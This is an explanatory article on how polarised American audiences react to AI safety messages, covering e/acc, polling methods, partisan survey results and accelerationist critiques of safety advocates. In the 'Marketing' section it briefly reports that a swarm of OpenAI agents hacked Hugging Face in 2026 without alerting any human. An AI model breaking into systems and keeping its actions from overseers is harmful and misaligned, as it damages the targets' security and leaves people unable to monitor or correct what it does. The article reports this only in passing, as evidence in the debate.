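# How polarised audiences receive messages about AI safety

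## The messages, the audiences and how reception is measured

Safety messaging is public communication meant to make people take the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) seriously or support measures against them. Scientists, campaigners, company heads and politicians produce it in open letters, interviews, testimony and advertising. It reaches people who already have opinions about technology companies, government and each other. These people form a polarised audience, meaning one split into camps that disagree on the issue, distrust each other, or both. Researchers have mostly studied these audiences in the United States, which has two large parties and its own disputes over regulation, so their findings may not hold elsewhere.

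### Three kinds of message

The simplest kind of message is the warning, which describes a danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no remedy, and in the accompanying text Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of guardrails, new institutions and global action but did not propose a particular law or limit.

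A promise, or techno-optimistic message, stresses the benefits of AI and says little or nothing about its risks. A well-known example is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023 by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen blamed regulation for stagnation and saw faster development and adoption of new technology as society's only viable path. Many promises don't include a political programme like his. A company that advertises AI as a future source of cures, for example, usually recommends no policy.

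Some messages describe both the benefits and the dangers of AI. A speaker can list them side by side or tie them together in a conditional message, which promises a benefit and names what people must do first to obtain it safely. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is a conditional message, though most of it is warning. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules. The benefit, described in the last paragraph, is a "long AI summer" in which society reaps the rewards of the systems it already has. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. When the newsletter AI Snake Oil criticised it in *A misleading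 open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the critique began by reproducing the alarmed passage about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control.

A listener may form beliefs from any of these messages about the danger (how likely, how bad, how soon), the speaker (honest, frightened, self-interested), and what should be done. These beliefs don't always change together. Someone who reads the extinction statement may accept that AI could kill everyone, but notice three company heads among the signatories and decide that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that the regulated firms shape to serve themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. That reader now worries more about AI but supports regulation less. A listener who hears a promise may conclude that the danger must be small because nobody mentioned it, or may dismiss the speaker as a salesman. A conditional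 message has the added risk that people hear only half of it.

The Future of Life Institute ran into trouble over the third belief almost at once. In its open letter, the signatories had already said that they did not want a pause on AI development in general. By 31 March, the institute was explaining again, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it sought no ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. Presumably enough readers had taken the letter as a call to stop AI that the institute thought the point worth repeating.

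### The audiences

Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Their opponents want a pause or a ban. A pause would temporarily stop some AI development, while pacing, a milder proposal, would slow it so that safety work can keep up. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, also hosted by the Future of Life Institute, is at the strict end of these proposals and has about 134,000 signatures. Its signatories want a prohibition on building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support.

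Another group of critics stresses present harms and corporate power. An article in Scientific American responded to the extinction statement by listing harms that AI products already cause, such as wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. These critics often want more regulation than the statement's signatories do, but they regard talk of extinction as hype that flatters the industry. Warnings about extinction can therefore put off people who strongly support AI regulation.

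*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues against dividing the debate into two sides, at least for the quarrel between researchers of present harms and researchers of extinction risk. Both groups think companies take responsibility too lightly, and they back many of the same policies. Open-source programmers, security professionals, start-up investors, libertarians and others fit neither group, and Bristow and colleagues knew of no comprehensive map of the field.

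Party supporters differ from the other audiences because what unites them has nothing to do with AI. Many will take their view of it from party cues, which are signals of where their party or its leaders stand. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Bristow and colleagues still found people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both sides who did not. They concluded that mainstream partisan politics had not entirely absorbed the dispute.

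Another audience is the large public with weak views. Most people have spent little time on AI risk, and when an interviewer asks about it, they form an answer from whatever comes to mind. Polls and experiments mostly capture this audience. A national sample of a thousand adults will contain few committed accelerationists, perhaps none, so evidence of how they respond comes mainly from what they write and say in public. Those statements are decent evidence of the arguments they use, but give little indication of how many people find those arguments convincing.

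### How e/acc and its labels arose

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is the online movement that gave AI accelerationism its name and much of its vocabulary. Nadia Asparouhova tells its early history in *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has supplied much of the money and staff for research on AI catastrophe.

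Two months after the announcement, the founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that markets extend the same process by steering resources to whatever proves useful. They also argued that regulators work from models far too simple for the system they are trying to steer, and suppress the variety on which adaptation depends. Probably few of the people who later put "e/acc" in their profiles joined because of the physics. But the same notes already contained a section of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a human across the board).

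The hostility is older than the two famous warnings of 2023, but the pause letter and the extinction statement gave it an occasion. According to Asparouhova, technologists normally promote their inventions and leave the worrying to outsiders, whereas now prominent AI scientists and the heads of the leading laboratories were signing warnings about their own work. Accelerationists found this timid and strange. During 2023 the movement gained well-known sympathisers, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Accelerationists also alarmed others. In a live audio discussion in March 2023, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out," and warned that their manner was driving non-profits to agitate for regulation.

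The labels come from this period of mutual provocation, though "doomer" existed earlier as internet slang for people in despair over things like climate change or peak oil. In the AI dispute, it is a mostly hostile word for people who think AI may cause human extinction. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist". Émile Torres, a critic of e/acc, suspects it is also a play on "incel", an online subculture of resentful, involuntarily celibate men. Torres adds in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that for accelerationists there is nothing worse than a decel. The word is now used more broadly, and the 404 Media headline applies it to President Trump.

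The Effective Altruism Forum essay *some reasons to not say doomer* argues against the label mainly because it turns "given the evidence I have, I believe this" into a fact about what sort of person one is, and people revise their identities far less readily than their estimates. The essayist had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the probability of catastrophe above about 80%, but found after asking around at a party that people understood the word in different ways. Few of the people it describes seem to call themselves doomers.

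### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, which is how far apart two camps are on an issue, from affective polarisation, which is how much they dislike each other. Either can be high while the other is low.

One early reply by present-harms critics to the pause letter is a fairly clean case of disagreement on the issue. The letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses profound risks. On 31 March 2023, that paper's authors responded through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accepted a number of the letter's recommendations and pointed out that the 2021 paper had proposed them first, but they disagreed about where the danger lies. These critics see it in harms already caused by what people and corporations do with automated systems, rather than in a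 future machine that escapes control. They therefore want regulators to target secrecy, unaccountable firms and exploitative labour practices.

The founders of e/acc are the better example of dislike, because they agree with their opponents on one important point. Bayeslord, the second founder, insisted that "reliability engineering is valuable work", meaning efforts to make AI systems dependably do what people want. In the same post, which Asparouhova quotes in The New Atlantis, he wrote that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." In diyhpl.us' transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), dated a few weeks before the pause letter, Jezos recalls of the group's origins that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety" and "bonded over that".

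The distinction matters to anyone writing a message. Bristow and colleagues recommend that the camps test contested claims empirically wherever they can. This is sensible advice for a disagreement about facts, but it will do much less for a listener who objects to the people doing the testing. The two conditions also reinforce each other through what political scientists call sorting, in which opinions that could vary separately cluster by camp, until a person's view on one question seems to indicate everything else about them.

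### Polls, survey experiments and dial tests

An opinion poll questions a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks. With 1,000 respondents drawn at random and opinion near an even split, chance alone can shift the result about 3 percentage points either way (a rise from 40% to 44% is 4 percentage points). Most polls now use online panels weighted to resemble the population, and their real error is probably larger. The wording of the questions adds further error. In its press release for the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety cited, as a sign of growing concern, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. Showing growth requires asking the same question at least twice. Agreement with a statement also doesn't show how much a person worries about the matter when no pollster is asking. And a poll doesn't identify what caused an opinion,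 so campaigners can't use it to determine whether any message worked.

Researchers measure the effect of a message with survey experiments. They randomly assign participants to groups, give each group a different text or video, and then ask everyone the same questions. Often one group reads something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the message. Often the texts contain the same facts and differ only in what they stress. A change of opinion caused by that difference is called a framing effect.

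Suppose 2,000 people take part, half of them read a warning, and support for an AI safety law is 44% among the readers and 40% among the rest. The estimated effect is 4 points, but the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 1,000 is about 4.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to 8. In a polarised audience, an average can also hide opposite reactions. If the parties are equally represented, a gain of 12 points among Democrats and a loss of 4 among Republicans also averages 4. Researchers must split the sample by party to detect this. With 500 readers and 500 non-readers in each party, the margin of error grows to about 6 points on each party's effect and nearly 9 on the gap between the two effects. A study large enough to detect an overall effect may therefore be much too small to show that the parties responded differently, and researchers can easily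 miss a small backlash in one of them.

A study's findings also depend on which of the listener's three beliefs the researchers ask about. A warning that raises concern by 5 points but lowers trust in the speaker by 10 looks like a success if they ask only about concern.

A dial test tracks reactions in more detail, second by second. Participants in a focus group, usually a few dozen people, watch a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like what they hear. Software averages the readings, often with a separate line for each party, so the campaign can see at which phrase the lines rise, fall or separate. This is useful for editing a script. But the groups are small, the participants are not a random sample, and everyone sees the same video, so there is no comparison group. The dial also measures liking, not persuasion. People may like a line because they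 already believed it, or turn the dial down at a sentence that unsettles them and changes their mind a day later.

In most survey experiments, participants answer questions minutes after reading the text, and any shift in their opinions is likely to shrink afterwards. By the following week, other concerns have displaced the message in their minds. Outside the study, people also hear the opposing case, often from someone they trust more. Some participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Participants are also paid to read the text, whereas an accelerationist scrolling past a warning from a "decel" may read no further than the name. Researchers can check for decay by questioning the same people again days or weeks later, ideally without mentioning the first survey. This costs more, and some participants never come back. If most of those who drop out were annoyed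 by the message, the effect will seem to have lasted better than it did.

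## How divided the public is about AI

Americans of both parties worry about AI, and majorities in both want the government to regulate it. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans and more inclined to slow development, by 5 to 20 points on most questions. Most of the evidence comes from several polls in September and October 2026. The results need careful interpretation because the pollsters asked different questions, drew their samples differently and defined the two sides differently.

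### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and President Donald Trump rejected the idea because he thought China would gain from it. Three national polls followed within about two weeks.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results by respondents' vote in the 2024 presidential election. The same share of Trump and Kamala Harris voters, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk of it and 27% a moderate one, compared with 26% and 29% of Harris voters.

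Public First also asked whether AI development should pause or continue. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report on the poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, 48% of respondents said that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said they should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were nearly split, at 44% to 40%. Among all respondents, 22% had no answer, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters, so people who had voted for neither candidate must have been much less decided. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a further finding from Politico that respondents disagreed on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall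 behind other countries, and that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop development, because most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Respondents wanted to slow it down instead, with government and companies sharing the responsibility. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Whether people expected AI to take jobs was a better guide than either to how pessimistic they were about everything else.

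The last of the three polls has the strongest sample. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The parties agreed on the government priorities that drew the most support. Roughly 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

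CBS News described the public as barely divided by party on AI, but a week later AP-NORC found a gap of more than 20 points between the parties. Opinion probably didn't change that much in a week. CBS was describing a range of attitudes to AI, whereas the AP-NORC gap comes from a single question about speed.

### Do the parties agree on the danger and differ on the remedy?

In the Politico poll, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, but the two groups are 14 points apart on a pause. They may see the same danger and disagree only about what to do.

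The zero gap comes from counting only the most extreme answer. Counting everyone who saw at least a moderate risk gives 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters, a gap of 11 points. If the sample contained about 700 voters for each candidate, chance alone could shift either gap by about 5 points, so a gap of 11 points can't be reliably distinguished from one of 14. The AP-NORC question doesn't settle the matter either, because "too fast" describes neither a danger nor a remedy. A 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque told Ortutay and Sanders that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI and feared it would make people lazy, but that the speed didn't bother her.

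Other pollsters have worded their questions about the dangers of AI and how to address them differently. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) describe a national poll they ran at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI for The Economist in late May and early June 2026. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate a list of risks, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

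| What respondents said | Source and date | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
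| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, in Blaze Media, September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Developers should pause | Politico, in Blaze Media, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 68% | 55% | 13 |
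| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The poll by Eichen and colleagues fits the neat interpretation fairly well. The October poll counts against it, because by then the parties were as far apart on extinction as they had been on a pause a few weeks earlier, and much further apart on inequality. The size of the gap seems to depend mostly on whether a question involves something the parties already disagree about. They already disagree about inequality but not about hacking, which majorities in both parties called a high risk.

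Democrats and Republicans differ in their concern about AI's environmental effects, but they support limits on new data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, at similar rates. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about what AI does to the environment, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. About 60% of respondents supported the limits regardless of party, and they shared worries about water supplies and electricity prices.

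The best evidence that the parties agree more about AI's effects than about policy comes from older surveys of politicians. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They asked the same people about many risks, benefits and policies, which makes the comparison much fairer than one between two polls. Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI on most items, but Democrats were consistently more willing to support policies in response. Several of those policies, though, were higher corporate taxes, a stronger social safety net and wage subsidies, which the parties have fought over for decades. The officials also differed on rules to make AI systems safe and fair, so the long-standing disagreement about the size of government can't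 explain all of the gap.

Support for a remedy also depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause "until safety is proven". When Politico set a pause against the benefits of carrying on, 48% supported it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% chose to slow down. Presumably some people who accept a pause when the alternative is full speed want something milder. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by more than 30 points, over twice the gap between Trump and Harris voters in Politico's poll.

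Other remedies divide the public far less. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Even if all the opponents were Republicans and Republicans made up only 30% of the sample, 7 in 10 Republicans would not have opposed the standards. People can also largely agree when a question raises competition with China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters were asked in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development, including majorities in every group. Respondents in Politico's poll had to consider actually falling behind, which is harder to accept.

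### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks whether people have been more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life each year since 2021. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned, counting independents with the party they leaned towards. By 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, those shares had risen to 59% and 46%. The Republican share then fell to 55% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 49% in June 2026, while the Democratic share stayed at 46% in 2024 before rising to 51% in 2025 and 56% in June 2026.

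The parties are now 7 points apart on this question, down from 14 five years ago, and Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more worried party. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI posed a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to Business Insider. In Politico's poll three years later, Harris voters were more alarmed than Trump voters.

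Concern about AI changed mostly among the most ideological members of each party. It rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely moved. This looks like an early stage of people dividing over AI along political lines. Those with the strongest political commitments would be the first to adopt their side's view, although Pew's figures can't prove that they did. Some worried people may also have changed party without changing their minds about AI. To check, pollsters have to survey the same people again, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did with 1,241 of its respondents that summer.

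The partisan gap in expectations about jobs has also reversed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so. Nearly all of the change was among Democrats, who became more likely to share the view most Republicans already held.

General feelings about AI now divide the parties more than predictions about jobs do. In April 2026, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 53% of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democratic voters had an unfavourable one. A few weeks later, YouGov still found the parties only 5 points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of more than 20 points, and chance can't explain so large a difference between the two polls. Republicans may have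 become more relaxed about speed once Trump had come out against slowing down. The change of pollster, sample and wording may also explain the difference, and it would take a second AP-NORC poll to tell.

### Four belief groups and seven countries

Two academic studies appear to contradict each other on how far politics shapes opinion about AI. In the first, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the study. The researchers asked what AI would do to prices, product quality and the job market, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people who gave similar combinations of answers, without using party, education or gender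 to form the groups.

People fell into four groups. The group most favourable to AI expected it to assist workers and make products cheaper and better. People who saw AI as a threat expected firms to replace workers to save money, and thought consumers would be harmed too. These beliefs predicted what people wanted from the government. Those who felt threatened preferred to delay or prevent job losses through regulation or bans on some automated systems, while the optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for instance through retraining. The groups also correlated with existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could exploit these divisions.

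The second study, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for regulation was strong in every country, and stronger among people who thought AI risky and among those who knew more about it. Left–right ideology made no difference.

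Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, to show how much each feature affects their choices. The proposals put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Putting safety first rather than innovation made a respondent 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and the other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans also preferred safety to innovation and government control to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. People on the left and the right again made similar choices.

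Both studies can be right. Borwein and colleagues asked who would gain and lose from AI, which is close to what parties normally argue about. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation at all, and so many people agree that it does that there is little room for groups to differ. They also estimated a single effect of ideology across seven countries. Left and right don't mean the same in China as in Brazil, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so a modest divide in the United States could easily disappear in the average. The timing may matter as well, since Pew found Republicans and Democrats only one point apart in 2025.

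A similar problem affects an American result that people might cite as evidence against polarisation. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removed much of the difference between the parties. A campaigner can learn more about the audience from the unadjusted figures, 66% and 54%.

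### Are politicians more divided than voters?

National leaders seem further apart than the people who elect them. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and prefers to let the industry regulate itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Democrats won the midterm elections that November, and Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes party leaders who believe that Trump's opposition to regulation gives them an electoral advantage. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in Denver that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties support regulation. He has an interest in saying so, but the polls mostly support him. Trump is at odds with many of his own voters, 44% of whom would pause AI development.

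Politicians are divided over AI within the Republican Party as well as between Trump and most Democrats. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump's position, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans in Congress may help Democrats pass safeguards. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum on AI in September. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have penalised states for regulating AI, after 17 Republican governors had opposed it.

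Local politicians look much like voters. Hatz and colleagues found that support for government regulation of AI among local officials rose between 2022 and 2023, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Eichen and colleagues found a 12-point gap among the public in 2025. The two surveys used different wording and are two years apart, and nobody seems to have asked politicians and voters identical questions at the same time. But the local results give no sign that politicians are much more polarised than the public. It is not known whether local officials have since followed national leaders.

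Elites and everyone else also differ in ways that have little to do with party. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job cared less than the rest about putting safety before innovation, but were keener on government rather than company control. The gap between specialists and the public is wider. Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, reviewed 13 polls and noted that 39% of AI experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 64% of Americans. This 25-point gap is larger than most of those between Democrats and Republicans.

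Voters have not settled on a party to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, gives Democrats a significant advantage. In the April Fox News poll, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, leaving only 3% who chose neither. Both parties look weaker when a question lets people answer "neither", as many do on AI.

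Few voters treat AI as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. The arguments of September and the midterm campaign may have raised that figure. But since many voters who think extinction is likely still rank other issues higher, a trusted politician could probably change their opinions about AI.

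## How accelerationists and other critics read warnings

Accelerationists dispute the danger of AI, but much of their response to warnings is about the people who give them. They ask what the speaker stands to gain, who would hold power under the proposed rules, and what everyone else would lose by waiting. Critics of the technology companies, many of whom want more regulation, share some of these suspicions. In the autumn of 2026, both groups and many safety advocates directed these suspicions at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

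### Regulatory capture

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, because they believed drink ruined lives, while bootleggers profited from it because it shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if safety rules kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He expected the bootleggers to get their way because he considered them cynical operators and the Baptists naive. As an example, he wrote that legislators meant the banking reforms after 2008 to deal with banks that were too big to fail,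 but that those banks then grew bigger.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Clark had written that advanced AI was "a real and mysterious creature" and that he was "deeply afraid". Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025).

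Andreessen's argument could be right even if everyone who warns about AI is honest, since bootleggers can profit from rules that Baptists demand. Sacks's charge is true only if people are spreading a fear they don't feel, or at least exaggerating it. To establish that, he would need private messages or testimony from insiders. Albergotti, an editor with long experience of judging corporate claims, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and said the charge was convenient for accelerationists in the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors.

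Whether Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture holds depends on the law. A rule that costs a start-up as much as it costs Google favours Google. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and almost no start-ups. Safety advocates usually answer the charge by pointing to thresholds like this one. Open-source developers have a better complaint, which is that many small companies build their products on models that a large company has released for free. A rule that discouraged such releases would hurt these small companies even if it didn't apply to them.

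That was one reason for the anger over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments that narrowed the bill, then cautiously supported the amended version. *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, a post by an accelerationist writer at From the New World, still described this as part of a regulatory capture strategy. The post quotes Garry Tan of Y Combinator warning the company that its paying customers were watching how "decelerationist" its policy staff made it. If Tan was right, supporting the bill was costing Anthropic business, which counts against the view that the company supported it for profit.

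The opponents of regulation have money at stake too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) names Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among the founders of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against advocates of AI regulation. Readers who discount warnings because of financial interest have the same reason to discount these reassurances.

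### Marketing

Critics of the industry, rather than accelerationists, have done most to develop the idea that warnings are a form of advertising. A customer who hears that a program is dangerously powerful will probably assume that it can also do routine office work. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, the linguist Emily Bender called the 2023 extinction statement a "media stunt" that made the technology look far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from biased systems, surveillance and exploited workers. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the software platform Hugging Face, saw it as a way for companies like OpenAI to control the narrative. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, made a similar point about a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI that Amodei published in early 2026, while Anthropic was raising money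 at a valuation of $350 billion.

Bender's charge is partly about motives and partly about the technology, and the part about the technology has become less plausible. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to hack Hugging Face without alerting any human. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it is no longer reasonable to dismiss autonomous hacking as science fiction.

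If executives exaggerate the danger of AI to sell products, they should be calmer in private than in public, because they have no reason to advertise to their colleagues. If they are more frightened in private, critics who accuse them of exaggerating are wrong about why they speak, although a sincere warning may still attract investors.

### A bid for power over others

Some accelerationists think that safety advocates want to decide what everybody else may build. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a partisan newsletter article from November 2026, divides "doomers" into those who want Anthropic to control AI and those who want governments to stop it. According to the article, both groups believe that ordinary people can't be trusted and that an enlightened few in the San Francisco Bay Area should take charge. The article treats the danger from machines as hypothetical and the powers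 that safety advocates request as real. Its main example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

MIRI's draft does contain those controls, and a person may reasonably think they are worse than the risk. They could outlast the emergency that justified them, or a government could use them against its critics. But the controls are little evidence of their supporters' motives, because people who expect extinction would ask for strict inspections whether or not they enjoyed having power. Better evidence would be whether they accept the same limits on themselves, and whether they want courts to review the inspectors and the powers to expire on a set date.

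Safety advocates reply that power is concentrating anyway, in a few companies that nobody elected. Accelerationists partly agree, and their usual answer is to let more people build and own powerful AI, for instance through open-source models. This would disperse power if the systems were safe, but if one person with a powerful model could cause a catastrophe, each additional owner would add to the danger.

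### A gift to China

In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen described Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk and argued that the United States should therefore move as fast as it could. Texas Public Radio uses this concern to distinguish the "tech right", including Sacks and Andreessen, from effective accelerationists in general. Both groups oppose regulation, but the tech right puts more stress on American supremacy. Its members argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world will get the same technology a little later from a government they trust less.

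The argument about China depends on how large the American lead is, how long the slowdown lasts and whether China would slow down as well. With a two-year lead, for example, the United States would still be ahead after a one-year delay. Safety advocates add that a system nobody can control is useless to whichever country builds it first. This won't persuade people who expect the systems to stay controllable, so the disagreement about China is partly about how dangerous the systems are.

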